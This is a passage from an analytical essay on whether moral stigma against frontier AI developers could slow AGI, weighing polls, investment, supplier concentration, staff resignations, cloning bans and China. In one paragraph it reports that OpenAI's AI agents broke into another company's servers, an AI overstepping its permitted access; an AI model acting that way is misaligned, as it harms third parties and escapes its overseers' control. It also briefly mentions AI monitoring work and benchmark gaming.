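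People also distinguish between companies. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), which collected spoken answers, respondents criticized Musk personally but praised Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. A stigma on frontier AI as a whole would have to cover both Musk's company and Anthropic. Distrust also has not risen steadily during the campaign. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but somewhat more than in 2023 and 2024.

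People can also distrust executives and want the government to regulate them without thinking them wicked. No national poll seems to have asked whether it is wrong to work at an AI laboratory, or whether people would avoid a friend who did. Without such a poll, nobody can say how far Miller's campaign has succeeded with the public.

### Effects on staff, students, data centres and customers

No one seems to have published a count of people who turned down jobs at AI laboratories, or resigned from them, because others condemned the work. Some researchers have left for reasons of conscience, but stigma caused those resignations only if other people's disapproval influenced them. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He acted on his own judgement, and he was among the most admired people in the field.

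One of the people Miller hoped to deter, an OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI do what people intend), wrote in the online debate that the tactic probably would not work. Other participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The researcher, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found such comparisons abhorrent and became less willing to talk to the people making them. This is only one reaction, from someone who already believed that working at OpenAI could make AI safer.

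There is no good evidence that stigma has influenced students' choice of subject or employer. In the CNBC poll, 45 per cent of young adults expected AI to harm their careers. A student who avoids computer science for that reason is responding to job prospects rather than stigma.

Opponents have had more success against data centres, and some local governments have refused to allow them. In March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. 72 per cent cited electricity costs as a reason, and 64 per cent cited water use. Companies can answer both complaints by paying for their own power, using less water or building elsewhere, but these measures would not satisfy someone who thought the work evil. Enough local refusals could still slow frontier research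 by making computing power scarcer, even if nobody in the field felt ashamed.

People evidently keep using AI even though it worries them. The March poll that Roser and Texas Scorecard cite, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 per cent. Their opinion of AI worsened over the same period.

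### Objections to stigmatizing developers

If stigma begins to affect the laboratories, it may drive out the most cautious people first, because those who already have doubts about AI are more likely to care when friends object. The history of genetics offers some support for this. The stigma of eugenics put off careful scientists more than committed eugenicists, and some of Glayde Whitney's strongest critics left the Behavior Genetics Association because of his speech. Miller replies that cautious employees have not slowed the companies down and mainly improve the companies' image. If he is right, little would be lost when those employees left. But he offers no way to tell what the companies would have done without them.

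Stigma may also fall on people who are trying to make AI safer. A commenter on Miller's speech complained that it listed rationalists among the enemies of religion, although they had done much of the early work on AI risk. Conservatives who believed Miller might then ignore the experts he agreed with. Another commenter thought the speech would make conservatives more likely to listen to those experts, because it presented their arguments to an audience that had rarely heard them. But angry crowds sometimes choose the wrong targets. Sandra Scarr, for example, received threats even though her findings on race and IQ might have been expected to protect her.

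Moral language might also make compromise harder. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with 4,756 American adults. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people, but the moral messages made them see the issue in more moral terms, while the non-moral ones made them see it in less moral terms. People who see an issue in moral terms may be less willing to compromise. A campaigner who wants a total ban might accept that risk, but non-moral arguments seem better for someone who wants companies and governments to negotiate a slowdown.

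One commenter feared that liberals would start to support AI if conservatives attacked it as a liberal project. Miller answered that he adapts his argument to his audience, and would talk to liberals about inequality. So far the fear looks misplaced, because liberals have become much more worried about AI since 2023. Miller does not deny that he is polarizing people. He thinks it should be done now, while opponents still have enough influence to stop superintelligence.

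The most serious danger is violence. Miller says he is not calling for it and that stigma is a peaceful alternative. But someone who believes that AI developers are traitors about to kill everyone's children may go further than shunning them. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence. One threat does not show that moral condemnation leads to attacks, and people who expect AI to cause human extinction might turn violent even if no one called the developers evil.

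## Whether funders or scientific critics could do the same to AI

The Carnegie Institution could close the Eugenics Record Office because it was the office's only funder and its advisers thought the research was poor. Frontier AI has many funders, most of them hoping for profit, and customers already pay tens of billions of dollars a year for its products. But AI development depends on a few chip makers and cloud companies, and on data centres that many Americans do not want near their homes.

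### Who pays for frontier AI

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment. The five include SpaceX because it owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though some of SpaceX's spending presumably goes on rockets.

| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
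|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion |

The total is close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence in a year. Governments could therefore do the field little harm by withdrawing research grants, but they could still refuse building permits or restrict chip sales.

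Until recently the big technology companies could pay for such projects out of profits. Microsoft still can, but the other four spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. Morgan Stanley counted about $770 billion of debt and leases on the balance sheets of seven companies, plus roughly $3 trillion of AI commitments not recorded there, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

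A separate Bloomberg count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also came to more than $3 trillion. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The companies report these figures differently, and some of the money is not for data centres. But a company whose board became ashamed of AI would probably still owe much of what it had committed.

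The laboratories also have customers. Anthropic's "run rate" (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). It had passed $65 billion by August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in April, and more than 1,000 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026).

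Even this revenue falls far short of what the laboratories plan to spend. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). That is about 14 times its August run rate. The company therefore still needs investors, and Geoffrey Miller is right that they could hurt it by refusing to invest.

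So far, investors have been eager to buy AI shares. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, in an offering worth $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls it the largest in history and reports that the shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price. The sale came soon after midterm elections in which voters showed what Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* calls a "dramatic backlash" against AI.

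### What shunning costs a company

Investors who shun a company sell its shares to someone else or decline to buy new ones. This hurts the company only if the remaining buyers demand a higher return and so pay less for each share. This required return is the company's cost of capital, and economists have tried to measure how much moral disapproval adds to it.

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk compared American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares with those of similar companies between 1965 and 2006. Pension funds and other institutions that answer to the public held fewer of the tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares, which earned roughly 3 percentage points more a year. Hong and Kacperczyk left weapons makers out of their main group because it was unclear whether Americans disapproved of them.

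That 3 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the cost of stigma. Tobacco companies also faced ruinous lawsuits, and investors want compensation for that risk whatever they think of smoking. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found that the extra return disappeared once they accounted for such companies' high profitability and cautious investment.

The campaign against apartheid is a more direct test, because many universities and pension funds sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In a 1999 study, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found that the main announcements had little discernible effect on share prices. Lenders had much more power. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and within weeks the government suspended repayments on much of the country's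 foreign debt. Chase was under pressure from campaigners, but it also feared losing its money as unrest spread.

A standard model of share prices gives a rough estimate for AI. Suppose that investors who own a fraction *f* of all wealth refuse to hold a company's shares. The others must then hold more of them than they would otherwise choose, and they want an extra yearly return of

extra return = *γ* × *w* × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*²) × *f* / (1 − *f*)

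Here *w* is the company's share of the whole stock market, *σ* is the volatility of its shares (the standard deviation of their yearly return), and *ρ* is their correlation with the rest of the market. The number *γ* measures how much investors dislike risk. It is about 2 if they expect the stock market to earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a volatility of 16 per cent. The formula includes the term 1 − *ρ*² because investors can offset part of the added risk by holding less of similar companies.

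For an AI company that makes up 2 per cent of the market, with a volatility of 50 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the first four terms multiply to 2 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. If investors previously required a return 4 percentage points above the company's long-run growth rate, the new share price is the old price multiplied by 4 / (4 + the extra return in percentage points).

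| Share of wealth that shuns the company | Extra yearly return | Fall in share price | Extra shares needed to raise the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.08 points | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.75 points | 16 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 3 points | 43 per cent | 75 per cent |

In November Anthropic raised about $118 billion by selling 1.42 billion new shares, roughly 8 per cent of the company. If investors with 80 per cent of the world's wealth had refused to buy, it would have had to sell about 13 per cent to raise the same amount. The existing owners would have lost a great deal on paper, but Anthropic could still have paid for its chips.

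These figures depend on the assumptions, and would be smaller if the shares were less volatile. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), applied a similar model to ethical investment in general and concluded that ethical investors would need more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by even one percentage point. Shunning every AI company at once would cost each company more than shunning it alone, but investors would also have to give up several of the largest companies in the stock market.

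The model also leaves out lenders, who could matter more as AI companies borrow more. Companies have to repay loans on schedule, unlike money from shareholders, and one with half-finished data centres may be unable to wait for a more willing lender. Fear of losses would probably influence lenders before moral disapproval did. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Investors were worried about cash, and Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off.

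### The few companies that AI depends on

An online commenter found Miller's reasoning sound but objected that pornography has prospered despite its stigma. Miller answered that a small crew can make pornography with a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas AI needs large investments, skilled staff and cloud computing, so stigma could obstruct it at more points. The chip supply chain supports his argument. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If any of the three refused to serve AI laboratories, it would set them back more than thousands of investors could.

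Suppliers have strong reasons not to cut off the AI laboratories. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares in November to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, most of which supply it with chips or computing. Amazon and Google, which also supply it, hold stakes that the Milwaukee Sun values at more than $100 billion. Nvidia has backed nearly one in three of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are now worth $1 billion or more, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia's Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* (2026). A supplier that cut off the laboratories would lose some of its best customers and reduce the value of its own investments, whereas Carnegie lost almost nothing by closing the Eugenics Record Office.

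Concentration therefore helps a government more than a shaming campaign. Officials can order a chip maker to stop selling to a customer, whatever the chip maker's directors think of AI. Stigma could still contribute if it led politicians to give that order, which is how Miller expects a ban to come about.

Local opponents have more influence over where companies build data centres. Yang's Chinese-language *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* relays a CNBC report from August 2026 that investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, how a slowdown in data centre construction would affect the company. On one day that month, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order setting strict standards for data centres, and Byron Donalds, who had proposed restrictions on them in Florida, won the Republican primary for governor there. A state's rules can affect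 dozens of sites, so they are harder to avoid than one town's refusal.

According to Gizmodo, CNBC's sources also expected Anthropic to list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk in the prospectus for its share sale. Companies list many possible dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence that the company was in trouble. But public hostility is a real danger to a business whose sales depend on computing power. A company earning $65 billion a year would lose about $3 billion in revenue if opponents delayed a tenth of its capacity by six months, assuming revenue rises in proportion to capacity. Such delays would make frontier AI slower and more expensive to develop but would probably not end it.

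### Failed predictions and working products

Eugenicists made predictions that took a generation to test, and some of the most important were wrong. Many expected average intelligence to fall because less intelligent parents had larger families. In 1932 nearly every 11-year-old in Scotland took the same intelligence test, and in 1947 researchers gave it to a new group of 11-year-olds, partly to measure the expected decline. The average score had risen from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76. Better schooling and more practice at tests may explain the rise, but eugenicists could no longer cite falling scores as proof of an emergency.

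People can check many of AI's results much sooner than they could check the claims of eugenics. A programmer who pays for Anthropic's coding tool finds out within hours whether the code runs. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A computer can check such proofs line by line, so even a hostile expert has to accept them. Nobody could verify Charles Davenport's pedigrees this way, because they depended on what field workers had decided to call feeblemindedness.

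Sales are a less reliable test than proofs. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers as well as its customers, so part of its revenue comes from companies with an interest in its success. Other customers may be paying for tools that will not save them money. If enough of them cancelled, AI could suffer another slump like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. The cause would be disappointment with the products, which is a different complaint from Miller's.

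### The case against AGI as a goal

Some AI researchers reject the goal of AGI without rejecting AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough case for this position. Sixteen researchers, some of whom worked at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, wrote the paper and presented it at one of the field's main conferences.

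Scientific critics begin with the term "AGI", which people use as if they agreed on its meaning. OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves value judgements, and that AI researchers often present these as purely technical decisions.

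A vague goal also leads to poor experiments. A researcher who has not defined "general" can treat almost any improved score as progress towards AGI, and no result would count against the idea. Scientists may then present what they find in the data as if they had predicted it. The paper also cites Gebru and Torres on how hard it is to test a system meant to do everything. Morgan made a similar complaint about feeblemindedness in 1925, because eugenicists had looked for its gene before agreeing on what the condition was.

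Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that luck and money have too much influence on which goals researchers pursue. For example, scientists pursue high scores on popular benchmarks because it helps their careers, even when the scores are a poor measure of practical use. Their other example is the long neglect of neural networks, which they blame partly on gatekeepers. This example also counts against relying on scientific disapproval, because the experts who disapproved of neural networks were wrong.

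They want researchers to choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and give other disciplines and the public a say in the choice. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and mention a proposal to grade AI systems by level, as engineers grade self-driving cars. They reply that any single goal would still crowd out others and that the word has attracted too much hype to be useful, but they accept that someone might find a way to pursue AGI without these faults.

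These arguments could change what universities teach, how reviewers judge papers and which projects win public grants. They might also lead to better tests of what AI can do. They would have much less effect on frontier laboratories, which could drop the word "AGI", announce separate goals for programming, medicine and mathematics, and keep training the same models. Anthropic already sells mainly to businesses, which buy its models for particular tasks and don't need to believe in AGI.

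The critics also lack the influence that Carnegie's reviewers had. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top universities have only a fraction of large companies' computing power, which gives the companies an advantage in setting the field's goals. An AI company can ignore a critical professor as long as its customers and investors are satisfied.

Scientific criticism may even weaken the moral case against AGI research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that people attach "utopian or dystopian characteristics" to AGI to support their demands for power and resources. Miller needs the public to believe the dystopian version. People who come to think of AGI as a marketing term may see no reason to shun those trying to build it. Opponents of eugenics did not face this difficulty, because the state could sterilize people whether or not the theory was true.

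## Whether researchers would leave, and where the work would go

Investors and scientific critics have limited power over the AI laboratories, but the laboratories still need staff to develop frontier models. Geoffrey Miller expects stigma to deter researchers because they care what friends and families think and could earn a good living elsewhere. How much their departure would slow the field depends on how many people it needs and who would hire those who left.

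### How many people frontier AI depends on

Nobody publishes a count of frontier researchers, but the contributor lists in technical reports give a rough idea. OpenAI credited about 280 people with GPT-4 in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 for its V3 model in 2024, including some business staff, and Google listed more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. If half a dozen companies each need 300 to 2,000 people, frontier AI depends on roughly 2,000 to 12,000 worldwide.

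There are so few AGI researchers that a campaign could plausibly reach them, but it would have to persuade most of them to leave. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers lost half of them, it would still have more people than OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4.

The companies can also afford to pay people to stay. Hale (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month (*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). With about 5,000 employees in mid-2026, the company would spend about $6 billion a year on staff, or 9 per cent of its August revenue run rate of $65 billion.

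AI now also does some of the researchers' work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop" its core business plan, which means using AI to do AI research so that each model helps build a better one. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so the plan is weak evidence of how far Anthropic has got. Mathematics offers better evidence of what a few people can do with AI. Anthropic reported that in September 2026 dozens of AI agents working under one of its researchers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI research is harder to hand over, because someone still has to decide which expensive experiments are worth running.

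Automation makes resignations less damaging. Let *h* be the share of a project's schedule that depends on people's work, while the rest depends on computers. If a fraction *d* of the staff leave and the others divide up their tasks, the project takes longer by

delay = *h* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

| Share of researchers who leave | Delay if people's work takes 80 per cent of the schedule | Delay if it takes 20 per cent |
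|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 320 per cent | 80 per cent |

The formula treats all researchers as equally useful, which they aren't. A few dozen people who choose the right experiments may matter more than hundreds of others, and losing them could hurt a laboratory badly. People in online debates have guessed that anywhere from 25 to 1,000 top researchers would have to leave to slow the field, but nobody outside the companies has good evidence for any of these numbers.

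### Extra pay for work that people think immoral

Economists have long suspected that employers must pay more for disreputable work. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public looked down on them. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested the idea with Swiss wage data and two experiments.

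They first asked 177 students how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with the wages of about 33,000 workers. Weapons, tobacco and lending were among the industries rated most immoral. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid 14.8 per cent more, after adjusting for factors such as workers' age and experience. With a second list of industries, chosen by research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study, the difference was 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using those of a more representative sample. These figures do not prove that immorality raises wages, because lenders, for example, may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

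The first experiment is stronger evidence of cause. Its 240 participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying, though this could mean less malaria treatment for children. Schneider and colleagues classed the 66 who lied only to their own advantage as less moral than the rest. The participants then competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to give a client honest advice, and in others it was to deceive the client, which would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. Everyone in a group could see who had taken the job, along with that person's photograph.

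Almost everyone was willing to give honest advice. The less moral participants applied for the dishonest job 91 per cent of the time. The others applied 62 per cent of the time, and about a fifth of them never did. Wages for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs a job, while dishonest advice paid on average 2.58 francs more. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though those who refused could see others getting paid. On average, employers filled fewer than four of the six dishonest jobs in each round.

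Moral objections therefore made labour scarcer and almost doubled its price. A frontier laboratory could probably afford that. On the figures above, a 14.8 per cent pay rise would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion a year, and doubling everyone's pay about $6 billion.

Stigma might affect who does the work more than whether anyone does it. The second experiment tested whether conscientious people would take a harmful job to do it less harmfully. Workers had to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computers filled any job that people refused, so refusing prevented no harm. People who took the job, however, could give up 0.20 francs to move less money. Even so, the more moral participants tended to avoid the job.

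People who took the harmful job gave up money to reduce the harm more often than people in a beneficial version of the job gave up money to do more good. Schneider and colleagues think higher earnings or guilt may explain this, but they are not sure. If AGI researchers behaved the same way, stigma would drive out many of the cautious ones, but not everyone who stayed would be reckless.

The participants knew that their work was harmful, whereas many AI researchers think theirs will do great good. Such researchers would want extra pay only if they cared what others thought. High pay also has a limited ability to keep people, because someone who has already made a fortune can afford to resign. A financial adviser told Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), that newly rich technology workers wanted to ensure their financial security. Once they have it, another year's salary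 may matter less than their conscience or their friends' opinion.

### Resignations and dismissals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted accusations that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nikitas's Greek article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (2026) lists nine other scientists who had resigned with warnings about AI. Even several times that number would be a small part of the field.

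Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories called for tools to slow automated AI development.

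Many researchers already think their work endangers everyone, which is what Miller hopes to persuade them of. According to Marks, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An outsider who calls the work dangerous does not address the fear of competitors. Researchers with very well-paid jobs also have a financial reason to accept that argument, and people who found it unconvincing probably never applied to Anthropic. Stigma might have more effect on students who have not yet chosen an employer. But a fall in applications would be hard to see from outside because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, job advertisements show only the posts a company wants to fill.

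People who leave one laboratory often join or start another. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that three founding members of Murati's company, Thinking Machines, were returning to OpenAI in January 2026. An AI researcher with a bad reputation would need only one willing company to keep working, just as German racial hygienists needed only one willing university to resume their careers.

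Employers also influence what staff feel able to say. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

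The three researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him more details about the objection. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

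Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. The company may have had good reasons to enforce its confidentiality rules, and the dismissals may also have made colleagues afraid to disagree, as the researchers say. Only safety researchers lost their jobs in this dispute, whereas Miller wants social pressure to fall on the people making AI more capable. Colleagues who share the three researchers' worries may now risk losing very high salaries if they say so.

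### Other names for AGI

AI companies have begun to use "AGI" less, but it isn't clear that stigma is the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI", because "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI", but Anthropic was already using that phrase in 2023.

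Other companies chose a more alarming word, "superintelligence". In 2025 Meta named its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft set up a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence". Frederick Osborn told eugenicists to avoid ugly words, but these companies adopted the name of the technology that campaigners want to ban. They evidently worried less about looking immoral than about appearing to lag behind their rivals.

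A taboo on a measurable activity would be harder to escape than a taboo on the word "AGI". Anthony Aguirre has proposed a limit on computing power, for example, but efficient methods have made such limits less reliable. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Someone could therefore obey a taboo set at that level and still build one of the best models in the world.

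In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on capability instead. Laboratories would agree how far AI could exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model useful and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting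 text.

Few people would be disgusted by a language model's perplexity score, but they might condemn a company for secretly breaking a limit it had promised to respect, just as sports fans who know nothing about hormones despise an athlete who fails a drug test. That kind of stigma needs a clear rule and a trusted tester first. For an activity this technical, rules may therefore have to come before condemnation, rather than after it as Miller expects.

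### The ban on human cloning

Public alarm can put AI on the political agenda. Coxon's resignation brought together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon was warning of danger more than asking the public to shun former colleagues, so fear may explain this response better than stigma does. The bill would also have to pass, and the ban would have to be enforced against companies and rival countries that have reasons to evade it.

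Human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is a more encouraging precedent for Miller than eugenics is. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty banning it for signature in January 1998, and in 2001 Gallup found that 88 per cent of Americans thought human cloning morally wrong. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born since.

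The British law of 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilization. Because the law banned one specific act, scientists could not get around it by renaming their work. They could still clone human embryos for research under licence.

Attempts at wider bans were less successful. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 to ban cloning for both research and reproduction, but the Senate never agreed, and the country still has no federal ban on either. Disgust at cloned babies was nearly universal, but governments at the United Nations disagreed about cloning for research. They gave up on a treaty and in 2005 passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. Governments that all fear superintelligence might likewise disagree about which AI research leads to it.

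Cloning research continued in areas the ban didn't cover. In 2013 researchers in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep. Companies now clone pets and horses. This work probably made a cloned baby more feasible, although nobody was openly trying to produce one.

The ban was easy to keep because few people wanted a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos to get its two healthy monkeys. Parents would have risked many miscarriages and a sick child. Most infertile couples could already use IVF or donated sperm and eggs, and a clone of someone they loved would have grown up as a separate person. Clinton's bioethics commission based its 1997 call for a ban mainly on the danger to the child, so even here moral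 disgust was not the only reason for the ban.

No large company lost its main business when governments banned cloning, and no country feared that a rival's clones would give it a military advantage. AI already has more than a billion users, and governments want it for their armies. A ban on only the most capable models would be easier to accept than a ban on all AI, because companies could still sell weaker ones. But while most people never missed cloning, customers and governments would know that they might be giving up a better model.

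### China, open-weight models and international talks

A stigma confined to the United States could move some of the work to countries that don't share it. Eugenic sterilization stayed legal in Japan until 1996. Opinion of AI is far more favourable in China, where 83 per cent of people in a 2024 Ipsos survey thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly educated city dwellers, which exaggerates the gap. But Ipsos also found in 2026 that people in Asia were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

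Researchers have strong reasons to work in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If Americans began to shun AI researchers, some of these researchers might go home, and fewer students might come. They would usually have less computing power in China, and Epoch AI thinks many of the most important innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power. Researchers who moved might therefore achieve less, so American stigma could slow the field somewhat even if nobody changed profession.

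Chinese companies are already close to the frontier. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies might catch up within months, though perhaps more slowly than before, because they learn from their rivals' products.

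Open weights also limit what stigma could undo. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't withdraw it, and they can run it privately without needing anything from a supplier except electricity. But training a better model takes far more computing than running an existing one, so stigma or law could still slow the development of the next frontier model.

A taboo can cross borders when governments share it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, and a Shenzhen court later sentenced him to three years in prison. But few parents wanted edited embryos, so China gave up little by punishing him. China has treated AI, by contrast, as a technology to keep from rivals. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies,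 though open-source releases are exempt.

American state governments have mostly asked AI companies for information. California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither law requires a company to stop development at some level of capability. The companies are also reluctant to stop alone. Anthropic has removed a promise to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

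That makes agreements between governments more important than public opinion in any one country. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this was not in any written statement. In September, the two governments had already announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

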